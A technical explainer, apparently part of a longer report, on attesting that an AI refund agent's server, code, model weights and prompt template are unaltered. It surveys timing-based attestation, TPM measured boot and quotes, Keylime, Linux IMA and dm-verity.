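Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer* (2005), implemented the idea on an Intel Pentium IV Xeon. The verifier sends a nonce at time t₁, and a small function on the untrusted machine returns a checksum of its own instructions at time t₂. The checksum must be correct, and the reply must arrive in time:

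t₂ − t₁ ≤ Δt

where Δt is the longest time that unaltered code should need on that hardware. Once the small function has passed, it hashes a larger program, sends that hash to the verifier and starts the program. The timing test thus protects the hashing code, and the hashing code then measures everything else.

Seshadri and colleagues cited Wurster's work and relied on the time limit to expose that kind of redirection. Their detector for rootkits, malware that hides inside an operating system, found every publicly known rootkit for version 2.6 of the Linux kernel. The result was useful but a weak test of the timing defence, because those rootkits were presumably not written to evade Pioneer.

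The guarantee requires that the machine gets no outside help and that nobody can write a faster checksum, which Seshadri and colleagues called an open problem to prove. It also depends on several narrower conditions:

- The verifier knows the exact processor model, its clock speed and its memory latency, and nobody has overclocked the processor.
- The machine has a single processor that runs one thread at a time.
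- No system management interrupt occurs during the check. These interrupts pause the operating system to run firmware.
- The program that Pioneer starts needs no other software on the machine and can run with interrupts switched off.

The refund agent's server meets almost none of Pioneer's requirements. A cloud customer may not know the exact hardware, and the processor has many cores that the hypervisor shares among customers. The server is always connected to a network. The refund tool also needs Python, several libraries and the operating system, so Pioneer could not start it as a self-contained program.

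Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi reported in *Conqueror* that researchers had also defeated Pioneer on the kind of machine it was built for, in one case through the same separation of code and data that undermined self-checksumming. They added that Pioneer's design did not consider attackers who control a hypervisor. They were presenting a rival scheme, so they had a reason to stress these faults.

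In *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices*, Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) demonstrated attacks on commodity wireless sensors, whose simple hardware rarely varies and so should suit timing checks better. Existing schemes relied either on tight time limits or on leaving no free memory for malicious code. One of their general attacks used compression to make room in a full memory. Another used a return-oriented rootkit, which builds malicious behaviour out of fragments of legitimate code, so the attacker does not have to add new instructions where the check will find them. They also attacked SWATT and a family of schemes called ICE directly, and argued that both would be difficult to fix.

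Two of the four researchers soon turned to hardware. They and their new co-authors (El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues, 2012) wrote that earlier software-based techniques "lack concrete security guarantees", and that existing security co-processors cost too much for cheap devices. Their design, SMART, added a small amount of hardware to keep the checking code in read-only memory and to let only that code use a secret key. Banks and colleagues describe how a device can enforce this restriction by allowing access to the key only while the processor is running instructions from the trusted read-only memory.

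POWERALERT also uses an external verifier, a box that measures the electric current the processor draws while it runs a checking program. Fawaz and colleagues measured current because a network round trip gives a poor estimate of how long a calculation took. The box starts checks at random moments and generates a different checking program each time, so an attacker can't prepare for a particular program.

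A single timing test leaves a gap between check and use, which random checks address. In a ten-day simulation, an attacker had to suspend malicious activity for longer periods to stay hidden from POWERALERT, or else run a higher risk of detection. The method still needs a sensor on the processor's power supply and a model of the processor's normal current learned while the machine is clean, and a customer who rents a virtual machine can't provide either.

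Timing research has continued, mainly for small devices. Surminski, for example, developed RealSWATT for embedded systems that must respond within strict time limits.

### TrustCheckpoints and the software-only root of trust

*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) makes the most ambitious recent claim for timing-based attestation, presenting its system as the first working "unconditional" software root of trust. The device stores no secret key and has no security chip. It restores its memory to a snapshot that its owner recorded while the device was clean, then proves to an outside verifier that the memory contains nothing else.

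The proof is a calculation over every word of the memory being checked:

H(v) = Σ (vᵢ ⊕ sᵢ) · xⁱ mod p, for i = 0 to d

Here vᵢ is the i-th word of memory, p is a prime number, and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. The verifier supplies a random number x and k other random numbers, from which the device computes each sᵢ. The device evaluates the sum with Horner's rule, which multiplies the running result by x and adds the next term. Each step depends on the previous result, so extra processor cores can't speed up the calculation.

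Virgil Gligor and Maverick Woo had earlier given this calculation a stronger theoretical basis than SWATT or Pioneer had. They proved, for an abstract model of a computer, that a correct answer takes at least k + 22 words of working memory and (6k − 4) × 6d clock cycles, except with a probability of at most 3/p. An attacker who keeps even one extra instruction in the checked memory must displace something the calculation needs. To get the right answer, the attacker must then move data to slower memory and back, and the delay grows with every pass.

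The prototype ran on a RockPro64, a small computer with an ARM processor. Checking 192 kilobytes of fast on-chip memory 500 times took about 9.59 seconds, with a standard deviation of 185 microseconds. A simulated attacker who moved one word to main memory on each pass added about 4,000 microseconds. When the attacker used a faster storage area, the delay fell to about 1,000 microseconds, or one ten-thousandth of the total checking time.

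Each scenario had 50 runs, and none of the three statistical tests missed an attack. Two raised no false alarms, while the third wrongly flagged 9% of clean runs when looking for the faster attack. The researchers chose that test's threshold by trying values in their own experiments, so the test might do worse elsewhere.

The evidence is weaker for larger memories. One pass over the board's 4 gigabytes of main memory took about 28 minutes. At that speed, checking the 140 gigabytes of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would take roughly 16 hours. The simulated attack caused a delay of more than 200 standard deviations, but one of the two statistical comparisons gave a p-value of 0.097, above the usual 0.05 threshold, probably because there were only a few runs. A quicker mode avoids the full scan by checking the on-chip memory first and then using the code there to hash the rest.

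The guarantee is "unconditional" in that it holds however much computing power the attacker has, but it does have other conditions. The person checking the device must physically possess it and connect it to a trusted microcontroller through a link with very steady timing. The processor must run at a fixed speed, and the owner must have measured its normal timing in advance. The hardware must be unaltered. Any component that can write to memory without going through the processor must be trusted or switched off.

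Those conditions are reasonable for a controller on an engineer's bench. But an AI server has network cards and graphics processors that write directly to memory, and it is usually in a building the agent's owner never enters. The researchers also expect modern x86 machines to be particularly difficult, since their system management interrupts run firmware that outsiders can't readily inspect.

TrustCheckpoints doesn't need protected hardware inside the device, but it needs the attached microcontroller as a trusted clock that the administrator can't alter. Without that clock, a correct answer would prove nothing.

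### A recorder and a key beyond the administrator's reach

Software publishers face a closely related problem when they use a signing tool to vouch for a release, because an attacker who alters the tool can make it sign something else. *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing* (Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias, 2024) considers having the tool include a hash of its own program file with each signature, but calls this "unsound" because a compromised tool can forge any claim about itself. The paper's system, DiVerify, requires evidence from outside the tool's control, and the paper compares three ways to obtain it.

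| Source of the evidence | What the verifier has to trust | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A separate process hashes the tool | The organisation's enforcement of the procedure | No special hardware |
| TPM measured boot | The hardware and the chain of software that starts the machine | A TPM |
| Isolated execution | The processor's isolation of the running tool | A processor with this feature |

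The separately computed hash is the easiest method to deploy and the weakest. Okafor and colleagues note that an attacker may tamper with the measuring process or replace the tool afterward. An administrator on the agent's server could do both.

Measured boot records the system's state in a TPM before the tool runs, so a tool that later turns malicious can't change that record. Isolated execution measures and runs the tool inside a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, which also leaves less opportunity to swap the tool between measurement and execution. A key that traces back to the processor's manufacturer signs the evidence.

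The ranking rests on reasoning about who can interfere with each measurement, and the experiments mainly measured speed. DiVerify's prototype, which ran the sensitive part of the signing tool in an Intel SGX enclave, signed a release in under 400 milliseconds. DiVerify's security proof assumes that the component producing the evidence works correctly and is outside the tool's control. The analysis also shows that in the mode designed for existing signing systems, which lacks such a component because it has no hardware attestation, a compromised tool can still produce a signature that the verifier accepts.

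The comparison suggests two requirements for the refund agent. First, something must record measurements of the software before that software can interfere, and software that runs later must not be able to erase or rewrite the record. Second, the verifier must receive the record signed with a key that the administrator can't read or use to sign a false one.

Protecting only the signing key or only the measurement record is not enough. If the shop keeps a signing key in an HSM but lets the server submit any hash for signature, an administrator can obtain a valid signature on a false measurement. If a protected chip keeps an accurate record but ordinary software reports it without a signature, the administrator can change the report on its way to the verifier. The hardware has to sign its own record together with the verifier's nonce, and the verifier has to keep the reference values on another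 machine.

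## Attesting the machine with a TPM

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) can provide the protected record and the protected key that the refund agent's server needs. It is a security processor, usually a separate chip on the motherboard or a protected part of the main processor. A TPM can't read the server's disk or memory, and it does nothing until software sends it a command. Attestation relies mainly on one command that adds a measurement to the TPM's record and another that signs the current record.

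### Measured boot

In *measured boot*, each stage of start-up, from the firmware to the bootloader to the kernel, hashes the next stage, sends the hash to the TPM and adds an entry to an event log before starting that next stage.

The record is useful because the TPM receives each program's hash before that program runs. If an intruder has replaced the kernel, the bootloader sends the altered kernel's hash to the TPM before starting it. The altered kernel can then hide files and feed false data to every program running on it, but it can't withdraw the hash.

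*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) sets out this procedure for routers, switches and firewalls. The aim is to measure all the code that runs during start-up, and any settings that affect security, because one unmeasured program could falsify all the measurements that follow. The same method suits a physical server, but virtual machines raise extra problems that the paper does not cover.

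The TPM keeps the measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). It has between 8 and 24 of them. Each holds one hash, and by convention different PCRs cover different parts of the machine.

| PCR | What it covers | A change that would alter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Firmware and its settings | A firmware update |
| 2 and 3 | Drivers for add-in devices | A new network card |
| 4 and 5 | Bootloader and its settings | Starting from a removable drive |
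| 7 | Secure boot keys and settings | Someone turning secure boot off |
| 8 and 9 | Whatever the bootloader measures, such as the kernel | A kernel upgrade |
| 10 | Files that Linux measures after it starts | A new version of a program |

Separate registers let the shop update one part of the server without changing the reference values for the rest. For example, a kernel upgrade should leave PCR 0 unchanged.

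### Secure boot and measured boot

Many machines combine measured boot with *secure boot*, a separate protection. With secure boot, the firmware checks the bootloader's signature and runs the bootloader only if an authorised key signed it, which can stop some attacks without outside help. Measured boot records whatever the machine runs but doesn't block it, so it offers no protection until a verifier reads the record and acts on it.

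Measured boot can expose an attack that secure boot lets through. *Attestation Security*, from the documentation for the open-source attestation system Keylime, warns that an attacker can install an old, flawed bootloader that still has a valid signature. Vendors struggle to revoke the signing keys because doing so would stop many legitimate machines from starting. With measured boot, the firmware records the old bootloader's hash, so a verifier that accepts only current versions will reject the server.

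Secure boot keeps unsigned code from running, and the verifier can tell from PCR 7 whether someone has turned secure boot off or added a signing key.

### Extending a register

Software can only *extend* a PCR, not set it to a value of its choice. To extend it, the TPM hashes the old value together with the new measurement and stores the result in the register.

new PCR = H(old PCR ‖ measurement)

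A toy function shows the effect with numbers small enough to check by hand:

h(p, m) = (10p + m) mod 97

Here p is the register's old value, m is the measurement, and "mod 97" means the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose the register starts at 0 and the server measures a bootloader (12), a kernel (45) and a settings file (7):

- (10 × 0 + 12) mod 97 = 12
- (10 × 12 + 45) mod 97 = 165 mod 97 = 68
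- (10 × 68 + 7) mod 97 = 687 mod 97 = 8

The register ends at 8. Changing one measurement, or the order of two, gives a different result.

| Measurements | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 45, 7 | 12 | 68 | 8 |
| 12, 46, 7 (altered kernel) | 12 | 69 | 18 |
| 45, 12, 7 (first two swapped) | 45 | 74 | 68 |

The toy function is easy to run backwards. An attacker who started the altered kernel and found the register at 18 could work out that extending it with 22 would bring it back to 8, since (10 × 18 + 22) mod 97 = 8. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that restores an earlier value.

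The shop should use TPM 2.0 because the older TPM 1.2 supports only SHA-1, and researchers have shown how to build two different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that an attacker could use such a pair to swap an approved component for a malicious one without changing the measurement.

Restarting the server returns the boot registers to their initial values, but it also makes the firmware start measuring again from the beginning. A few other registers can be reset without a restart. Schear, Cable and colleagues (2016), in *Bootstrapping and Maintaining Trust in the Cloud*, reset PCR 16 on a running machine to use it for temporary data. Because it can be reset this way, PCR 16 is unsuitable for a permanent record.

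### The event log

One PCR may combine thousands of measurements, and its final value doesn't show what they were. The event log therefore lists each measurement in order, with a note of what produced it.

The log is an ordinary file or area of memory, so an administrator can edit it. The verifier detects edits by *replaying* the log, which means repeating every extension and comparing the result with the register. Suppose an attacker starts the altered kernel and then changes its log entry from 46 to 45. Replaying the edited log gives 8, but the register contains 18, so the log must be false.

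Early in start-up, the same programs run in the same order every time, so the verifier can compare a register with one approved value and needs the log only to diagnose a mismatch. Once the operating system is running, programs start in an unpredictable order and there may be no single correct value, so the verifier has to replay the log and judge each entry separately.

### Keys and enrolment

A signed record is useful only if the verifier knows that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM in the right server. TPMs use two keys for this.

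The *endorsement key* is permanent and unique to each TPM. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the key's public half, which shows that the TPM is genuine. The private half stays inside the TPM, which uses it to decrypt messages during enrolment.

The TPM signs its reports with an *attestation key*. This key is restricted, meaning that the TPM uses it to sign only reports that the TPM itself has produced, so an administrator cannot have it sign a false report they wrote.

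The verifier must also confirm that both keys are in the same TPM. Otherwise an attacker could pair a genuine endorsement certificate with an attestation key created in software. Schear and colleagues, who created Keylime, designed an enrolment exchange for a server called the registrar:

1. The refund agent's server sends the registrar its name and the public halves of both keys.
2. The registrar checks with the manufacturer's certificate that the endorsement key belongs to a genuine TPM.
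3. The registrar creates a random secret and encrypts it with the public endorsement key, together with a hash of the public attestation key.
4. The server passes the encrypted message to its TPM. The TPM releases the secret only if it holds the private endorsement key and also holds the attestation key that matches the hash.
5. The server uses the secret to compute a keyed hash of its own name and sends back the result. The registrar checks it and marks the attestation key as valid.

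The process fails at the second step if the TPM is fake, because no manufacturer has signed its endorsement key. If the TPM is genuine but the attestation key was created in software, the process fails at the fourth step because the TPM holds no key that matches the hash.

The exchange is secure only if nobody else has a copy of the private endorsement key. *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka et al., 2024) examined 78 TPM firmware versions from six vendors and found that makers of separate TPM chips often generate this key on other equipment and then load it into the chip. Some manufacturers describe the practice in their certification documents. The shop therefore relies on the manufacturer to have destroyed any other copy, because anyone who had one could decrypt the registrar's secret and enrol a software key.

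Enrolment doesn't establish which server contains the TPM, because the endorsement certificate doesn't name the server. The Trusted Computing Group, which writes the TPM standard, left that information out on purpose. According to Keylime, the standard requires someone to link the TPM to its server before anyone relies on the TPM's reports, but provides no built-in way to do so.

Without that link, an intruder on one of the shop's ten servers could forward the verifier's request to a healthy server and return the healthy server's report. The report would be genuine and fresh but describe the wrong machine. Fedorkow and colleagues prevent this with two certificates from the manufacturer that carry the same serial number, one for the device's identity and one for its attestation key. The shop could instead keep its own inventory, in which an engineer records each server's attestation key during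 installation.

### The quote and the verifier's checks

The signed report is called a *quote*. Broken by Design's *TPM2 Quote* lists its fields, the most important of which are these:

quote = Sign(attestation key, nonce, clock and restart counts, list of PCRs, H(PCR values))

The verifier supplies the nonce and chooses the PCRs. The TPM reads those registers itself, so the server's software can't substitute other values. The restart count lets the verifier detect any restart since the last quote, even a brief one.

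Because the quote contains a hash of the registers, the server sends the event log separately. The verifier then makes five checks.

1. *Certificate chain.* The attestation key must trace back to a genuine TPM, through either a manufacturer's certificate or the registrar's enrolment record. It must also belong to the server that the verifier meant to check.
2. *Signature.* A change to the quote after the TPM signed it makes the signature invalid.
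3. *Nonce.* A different nonce suggests that someone has replayed an old quote.
4. *Event log.* Replaying the log must give the register values that the TPM signed.
5. *Reference values.* The log entries that matter to the shop must match approved software and settings.

The verifier should stop trusting a server that fails any of these checks. It should also stop trusting one that doesn't reply, because blocking the request is an easy way to avoid a bad result. Fedorkow and colleagues also set a limit on the time between the request and the reply.

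The first four checks have the same result for everyone, but the fifth depends on the operator's policy. For instance, if a log entry shows that a server started from a removable drive, some administrators would treat that as a security violation and others as an approved way to repair a machine. The software's supplier normally publishes signed reference values for its releases, and the operator decides which ones to accept. The operator should add a new kernel's hash to the approved list before upgrading, and remove the old hash once every server runs the new kernel. Otherwise, an attacker can reinstall the old kernel and still pass the check.

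In *TPM-Attest*, Gedela and Yaswanth (2026) built a verifier that makes most of these checks before a Linux computer can join an online game. Each nonce is 32 bytes long, expires after 30 seconds and can be used only once. The verifier rejected all 500 sessions they ran with five kinds of tampering: replacing a program, deleting log entries, duplicating log entries, replaying a quote and imitating a TPM in software.

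This is good evidence that the software performs its checks, but weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar attacks, because the test repeated each kind of tampering 100 times. The 500 sessions included no intact computers, so they don't measure how often the verifier would reject one by mistake. In a separate test, Gedela and Yaswanth changed the memory of a running game in two ways. As they expected, both changes went undetected because nothing measures a program's memory after it starts.

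### What an administrator can and can't do

The benefit of a TPM is clearest against an attacker who gains administrator rights after the server has started. This attacker can send commands to the TPM and edit anything that ordinary software stores.

| What the attacker tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Edits or deletes a log entry | Replaying the log no longer gives the signed value |
| Adds a measurement to a PCR | The PCR changes, but still reflects every earlier measurement |
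| Writes a false quote | The TPM won't sign it with the attestation key |
| Sends yesterday's quote | The nonce is wrong |
| Copies the attestation key | The private key never leaves the TPM |
| Restarts the server | The firmware measures everything again |
| Blocks the reply | The verifier has no evidence and fails the server |

The attacker can add measurements and request true quotes, but can't remove a measurement or sign a false quote. Software that was measured before it ran therefore can't erase the record of itself. If someone replaces the kernel to keep control after a restart, the new kernel will leave a hash that the verifier doesn't recognise, a protection that software-based checks don't offer.

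A passing result is now some evidence that the machine is intact, by the same odds calculation used for software-based checks. The chance of a pass is almost zero if the attacker has altered anything that the server measures at start-up, but it is still 1 if the attacker has changed only the memory of running programs.

An attacker who can add measurements gains only a limited advantage. Keylime points out that the TPM doesn't check which program sent a measurement, so an administrator can add the hash of an approved program without running it. In the boot log, an extra entry would look out of place because it would come after the entry that marks the end of start-up, but later logs have no such marker. The verifier should therefore look for entries it doesn't recognise and not treat an approved entry as proof that the program is running.

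An administrator can also make a healthy server fail attestation by adding a meaningless measurement. The server is then out of service until it restarts, which could be a nuisance if the shop has no other way to pay refunds.

### Trusting the first measurement

A TPM records the hashes it receives without checking that they are correct. If the program that takes a measurement reports the wrong hash, the TPM will record it and later sign a quote that includes it.

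If the server's first firmware code is malicious, it can start an altered bootloader but send 12, the measurement of the approved one. The altered bootloader then starts the altered kernel and sends 45 instead of 46. The settings file adds 7, the register reaches 8, and replaying the log also gives 8. All five checks pass on a compromised server, even though the TPM is genuine and working correctly.

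An altered bootloader couldn't do this alone, because sound firmware would have recorded the bootloader's real hash before starting it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier stage except the first code that runs, which no earlier code can measure. The verifier has to trust this first code, which specifications call the *root of trust for measurement*.

Fedorkow and colleagues stress that neither the TPM nor its supplier can guarantee that this code is trustworthy. The server's manufacturer has to protect it, for example by putting it in memory that nobody can rewrite, accepting only signed updates, or adding a hardware check. In the example from Keylime's documentation, a separate management processor on the server's motherboard ensures that only authentic firmware loads. The shop should ask its server manufacturer which of these methods it uses before relying on TPM quotes.

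### Keylime

A developer can assemble a basic attestation system from open-source command-line tools by following the tutorial from tpm2-software (2020). Keylime does the same job continuously for many servers. It began at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and now belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source cloud software. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-TLS*, describe its four components:

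- The *agent* runs on the server under examination, collects the logs and asks the TPM for quotes. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with AI.
- The *registrar* enrols each TPM and stores its public attestation key.
- The *verifier* requests quotes, checks them and raises an alarm when a server fails.
- The *tenant* is a command-line tool that operators use to add and remove servers.

To monitor the refund agent's server, an engineer installs Keylime's agent on it and lets the registrar enrol the TPM. The engineer then uses the tenant tool to give the verifier a policy with the approved measurements. The verifier polls the server at regular intervals, sending a new nonce each time.

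Keylime's agent doesn't need to be trustworthy, because it only relays evidence signed by the TPM. Keylime's *Attestation Security* assumes an attacker who controls the network and the monitored server's files and memory, but not the verifier, the registrar, the TPM or the software that takes the measurements. The verifier and registrar should therefore run on machines that the server's administrator can't change.

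When a new server enrols, Keylime by default confirms that its TPM is genuine but doesn't confirm which server it is. The server's Keylime agent can choose its own identifier, so a compromised server could enrol under another server's name and receive the wrong policy. To prevent this, the engineer has to compare the endorsement key with the one in the actual server, use certificates that contain serial numbers, or connect Keylime to an inventory.

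Operators can choose what happens when a server fails attestation. Schear and colleagues connected their prototype to a certificate authority, a configuration manager and a store of passwords and keys, all of which could cut off a failed server. The shop could have the payment service stop accepting refunds from that server. Keylime can also use file measurements from Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which extends the record beyond the boot software to programs such as the refund tool.

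### How long a quote takes

Signing is slow on many TPMs because manufacturers design them for security and low cost. Published timings vary widely.

| System | Time to produce a quote | Time for a complete check |
|---|---|---|
| Schear and colleagues, physical TPM (2016) | 0.73 seconds | 0.78 seconds |
| Schear and colleagues, virtual TPM (2016) | 0.07 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| Gedela and Yaswanth, Intel firmware TPM (2026) | 2.10 seconds | 15 seconds at first, then about 3 |

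Schear and colleagues' figures are ten years old and come from one test machine, so they indicate only the rough scale. Most of the initial 15 seconds that Gedela and Yaswanth reported went to reading a log of about 8,000 entries and building a tree of hashes from it. Saving the hashes for reuse cut that step from 12.2 seconds to 0.18 seconds.

Gedela and Yaswanth's 2.10 seconds for a quote is surprisingly long for a recent computer. Svenda and colleagues found that one common type of TPM signature took between roughly a hundredth of a second and a few tenths, depending on the TPM model. The 2.10 seconds probably includes work besides the signature, because Gedela and Yaswanth timed a command-line program that requests the quote. System designers should time the TPMs they plan to use.

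Checking a quote is much faster than producing one. Schear and colleagues' verifier took about 5 milliseconds per quote, and a single machine could handle up to 2,500 a second. That test used ready-made quotes to avoid waiting for real TPMs, so it measured only the verifier's capacity. Distance reduced the rate. In a test with 250 simulated servers, it fell from 937 quotes a second with a network delay of 4 milliseconds to 141 with a delay of 150 milliseconds.

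For a shop with ten servers, the polling interval matters far more than any of these times. If the verifier polls once a minute, an altered server could go unnoticed for about a minute after it restarts. The payment service can close most of this gap by requiring a verdict perhaps no more than ten seconds old before it pays a large refund. Requesting a new quote for every small refund would add a delay of up to several seconds and keep the TPM busy.

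### Discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs

All TPMs accept similar commands, but they differ in how well they protect their keys and registers.

| Type | Where it runs | What the shop has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | A separate chip | The chip's maker and the wiring to the processor |
| Integrated | Dedicated hardware inside the processor package | The processor's maker |
| Firmware | Protected firmware on the main processor | The processor's maker and its firmware |
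| Virtual | Software that the cloud provider runs | The cloud provider |
| Simulator | An ordinary program | Everything on the machine, so it is suitable only for testing |

A discrete TPM has its own tamper-resistant package, but someone with physical access may be able to tap or interfere with the wires that connect it to the processor. A thief could also move the chip to another machine, which would then appear to be the original. Firmware and integrated TPMs have no exposed wires, but they are harder to examine from outside, and a flaw in the processor's firmware could expose their keys.

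Independent certification is also uneven. Svenda and colleagues found 85 security certificates for TPM 2.0 products in records up to 2023, but none covered Intel's or AMD's firmware TPMs or the integrated ones based on Microsoft's Pluton design. Certification is a useful sign of care, but researchers have found serious flaws in certified chips.

Virtual TPMs matter most for the refund agent, because it runs on a shared cloud machine. A virtual TPM normally runs outside the customer's virtual machine, so an administrator inside that machine can't reach the keys or rewrite the registers. The protection described for physical servers therefore still works against that administrator, but not against someone who controls the hypervisor. That person may be able to read the virtual TPM's keys or change its registers directly.

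Keylime warns that customers usually have to trust the provider's claim that a virtual TPM follows the standard. Microsoft has had two virtual TPMs certified, but under a scheme that tests cryptographic modules in general. Most virtual TPMs also lack a manufacturer's certificate that leads back to hardware. The shop should get the endorsement key directly from the provider, because if it accepts whatever key the server presents, an attacker can substitute their own virtual TPM. Google Cloud lets customers get the key through a secure web address.

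Schear and colleagues tried to connect virtual TPMs to hardware with a *deep quote*. The virtual TPM produced a quote, and the physical TPM then signed a hash of that quote along with measurements of the hypervisor. Customers can't inspect most commercial hypervisors, so they could only compare those measurements with a list the provider published. Publishing the list would still commit the provider to using the same hypervisor for everyone, which would make it harder for the provider to spy on one customer with a special version.

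A deep quote took 1.39 seconds in 2016, about twice as long as an ordinary quote from the same physical TPM. Keylime's developers never extended the feature beyond TPM 1.2, and most hypervisors today offer no equivalent. Customers who don't want to trust their provider's hypervisor can rent a whole physical server with its own TPM, or use a confidential virtual machine, which the processor isolates from the host. The processor can also attest to the confidential machine's virtual TPM, but some providers still require customers to trust part of the provider's software.

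## Extending the measurements to the agent's code, model and prompts

Boot measurements end with the kernel, but the refund tool, policy code, model and system prompt all load later. An intruder can therefore edit the refund tool without changing the boot registers, and the server will still pass every boot check.

MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft the US research organisation released for public review, sorts evidence into three layers. Platform evidence covers protected hardware and firmware, image evidence covers an application's fixed files, and runtime evidence covers the kernel and processes as they run. Most of the remaining work for the refund agent is in the image layer, because its tool code, policy code, model weights and prompt template are all files.

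### How Linux measures files

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can extend the TPM's record to files. As Gedela and Yaswanth describe, whenever a program starts or a process loads a shared library, the kernel hashes the file, adds an entry to a measurement list and extends PCR 10 with it. The kernel does this before the new code runs, so a malicious program can't prevent its own measurement.

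An entry for the Python interpreter looks like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
10  7f3a…  ima-ng  sha256:c41e…  /usr/bin/python3.12
```

Each entry in the measurement list contains the platform configuration register (PCR), the hash of the entry, the entry's format, the file's hash and the file's path. Every list begins with a hash of PCRs 0 to 7, which ties it to the preceding boot. The verifier replays the list against the signed value of PCR 10, then looks up each file's hash in a list of approved hashes.

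The kernel normally adds an entry only the first time it accesses a particular version of a file. The list therefore shows which programs have run since the server started, including any that an intruder has since deleted, but not which of those programs are still running.

IMA measures only the files that its policy selects. An administrator could restart the server without a policy and get an almost empty list that replays correctly. Gedela and Yaswanth's verifier rejects any list with fewer than 500 entries, which would catch this but not a policy that skips only the agent's folder. Checking the policy itself is safer. The boot log can record the kernel's start-up options, and IMA can measure its own policy file when the system loads it.

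### Why measuring Python doesn't measure the agent

The refund tool is a text file that the Python interpreter opens. The kernel handles this the same way as opening a spreadsheet. An IMA policy that covers only programs and shared libraries records the approved hash of Python whether the interpreter runs the approved refund tool or an altered one.

The kernel measures the agent's main script if the shop runs it directly as a program. If the shop instead starts Python and gives it the script's name, the kernel measures only Python. In both cases, the kernel does not measure the modules that the script imports.

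Linux's built-in `tcb` policy also measures every file that the root account reads. That would cover the agent's scripts if the agent ran as root, but an agent with root access could alter the checks on itself. The better arrangement is to give the agent its own account and write an IMA rule for it. There are two obvious ways to write one:

| Rule | What it measures | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| `measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=MAY_READ uid=1500` | Every file that the agent's account reads | Includes logs and customer uploads, whose hashes nobody can approve in advance |
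| `measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=MAY_READ fowner=1600` | Every file that belongs to the release account | Misses a module that an intruder adds under another owner |

The `uid` rule is safer because it covers an unapproved module wherever the intruder puts it. The shop can keep the list manageable by storing customer files on a separate disk that IMA ignores, as long as Python can't import modules from that disk.

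The `uid` rule also covers Python's cache files, which can cause false alarms. These files record modification times, so their hashes can differ between servers with identical code. The engineer can avoid this by building the cache files once and shipping them with the release, or by stopping Python from writing them.

Linux 6.14 added a more direct method. An interpreter calls the kernel to check a script before running it, and IMA can measure the script during that check. This works only with interpreters that make the call.

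None of these rules covers changes in memory, so IMA would miss a malicious library that replaces a function in the refund agent after start-up.

Sasaki and colleagues narrow this gap with a small background program that rehashes an application's code each time the application calls a protected service. IMA measures the background program at start-up, and Linux access controls prevent other programs from using the TPM's signing key. The design assumes that nobody can alter the kernel or the background program after boot, so it does not protect against an attacker who gains control of the kernel.

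### False alarms after operating-system updates

Ruffin and others tested continuous checking with Keylime and IMA. According to Sasaki and colleagues' summary of the study, unexpected operating-system updates caused healthy machines to fail attestation. The study also identified five weaknesses that let an attacker evade IMA's detection.

An automatic update can cause these false alarms because it may replace hundreds of programs overnight. When each new version first runs, IMA records a hash that isn't on the approved list, and the verifier can't distinguish a security patch from an intruder's replacement. The entry stays in IMA's log until the server restarts, so the alarm continues until somebody approves the new hash or reboots the server.

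Ruffin and others reduced the problems by generating the approved list dynamically. The shop could do something similar by turning off automatic updates, collecting new packages on its own build machine, checking the publisher's signatures and adding the files' hashes to the list before any server installs them. Sasaki and colleagues point out that the method still depends on continuous online monitoring.

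### Putting the agent in a read-only image

An alternative is to make the files unchangeable and measure them all at once. dm-verity, a Linux feature that Android and ChromeOS use, does this with a tree of hashes.

The release engineer builds a disk image that contains the operating system, Python, the libraries and the agent. A tool divides the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each one. It packs those hashes into new blocks, hashes the new blocks and repeats until one hash remains, called the *root hash*. Changing any byte in the image changes the root hash.

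The kernel receives the root hash at start-up and checks each block against the hash tree when it reads the block from disk. If an administrator alters the disk, the changed block no longer matches and the read fails. IMA in its measuring mode would record an altered file but still let it run.

The method solves the problem with scripts because it covers every file in the image, however Python opens it. The verifier can also compare one value instead of thousands if the kernel's start-up options include the root hash and the bootloader measures those options. An operating-system update becomes a new image with a new root hash, which the shop approves before installing it. However, the shop has to build and deploy a new image for every patch.

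The agent still needs a writable disk for its logs and saved data. An administrator could put an altered refund tool there and start Python with it, and the read-only image would still pass verification. Disabling program execution on the writable disk wouldn't prevent this, because Python only needs to read the file. The shop should keep the IMA rule for files that the agent reads from outside the image. The IMA list will be much shorter because dm-verity already covers everything inside the image.

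### Large model files

Model weights can go in a dm-verity image of their own, so that the shop can update the model without rebuilding the operating system. For 140 gigabytes of weights, the numbers are manageable:

- The image has about 34 million blocks.
- Each hash block holds 128 hashes, so the tree has four levels.
- The tree takes up about 1.1 gigabytes, or 0.8% of the size of the weights.

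The server can start loading the model immediately, since the kernel checks each block as it is read. Hashing the whole file first would take longer and leave time for someone to swap the file before the server loaded it. IMA can record the root hash when the server attaches the model's image, which puts the model's identity in PCR 10. The disk check doesn't protect the weights once they are in memory.

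The tokenizer, the prompt template and any adapters belong in the same image. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that customises a model, and swapping it can change the agent's decisions as much as editing the model.

This works only if the shop runs the model itself. If the model runs on another company's servers, the shop can record only the model's name and version.

### Prompts that change with each request

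The refund agent's full prompt includes the date, the customer's message and the order details, so its hash is different every time and no one can compute a reference value for it in advance.

The fixed parts of the prompt, which are the standing instructions and the template, go in the read-only image along with the code that fills in the template. The template can then be checked against an approved value. For each request, the agent also hashes the complete prompt and includes the hash in a signed record, so an auditor can later confirm which text the agent reported using.

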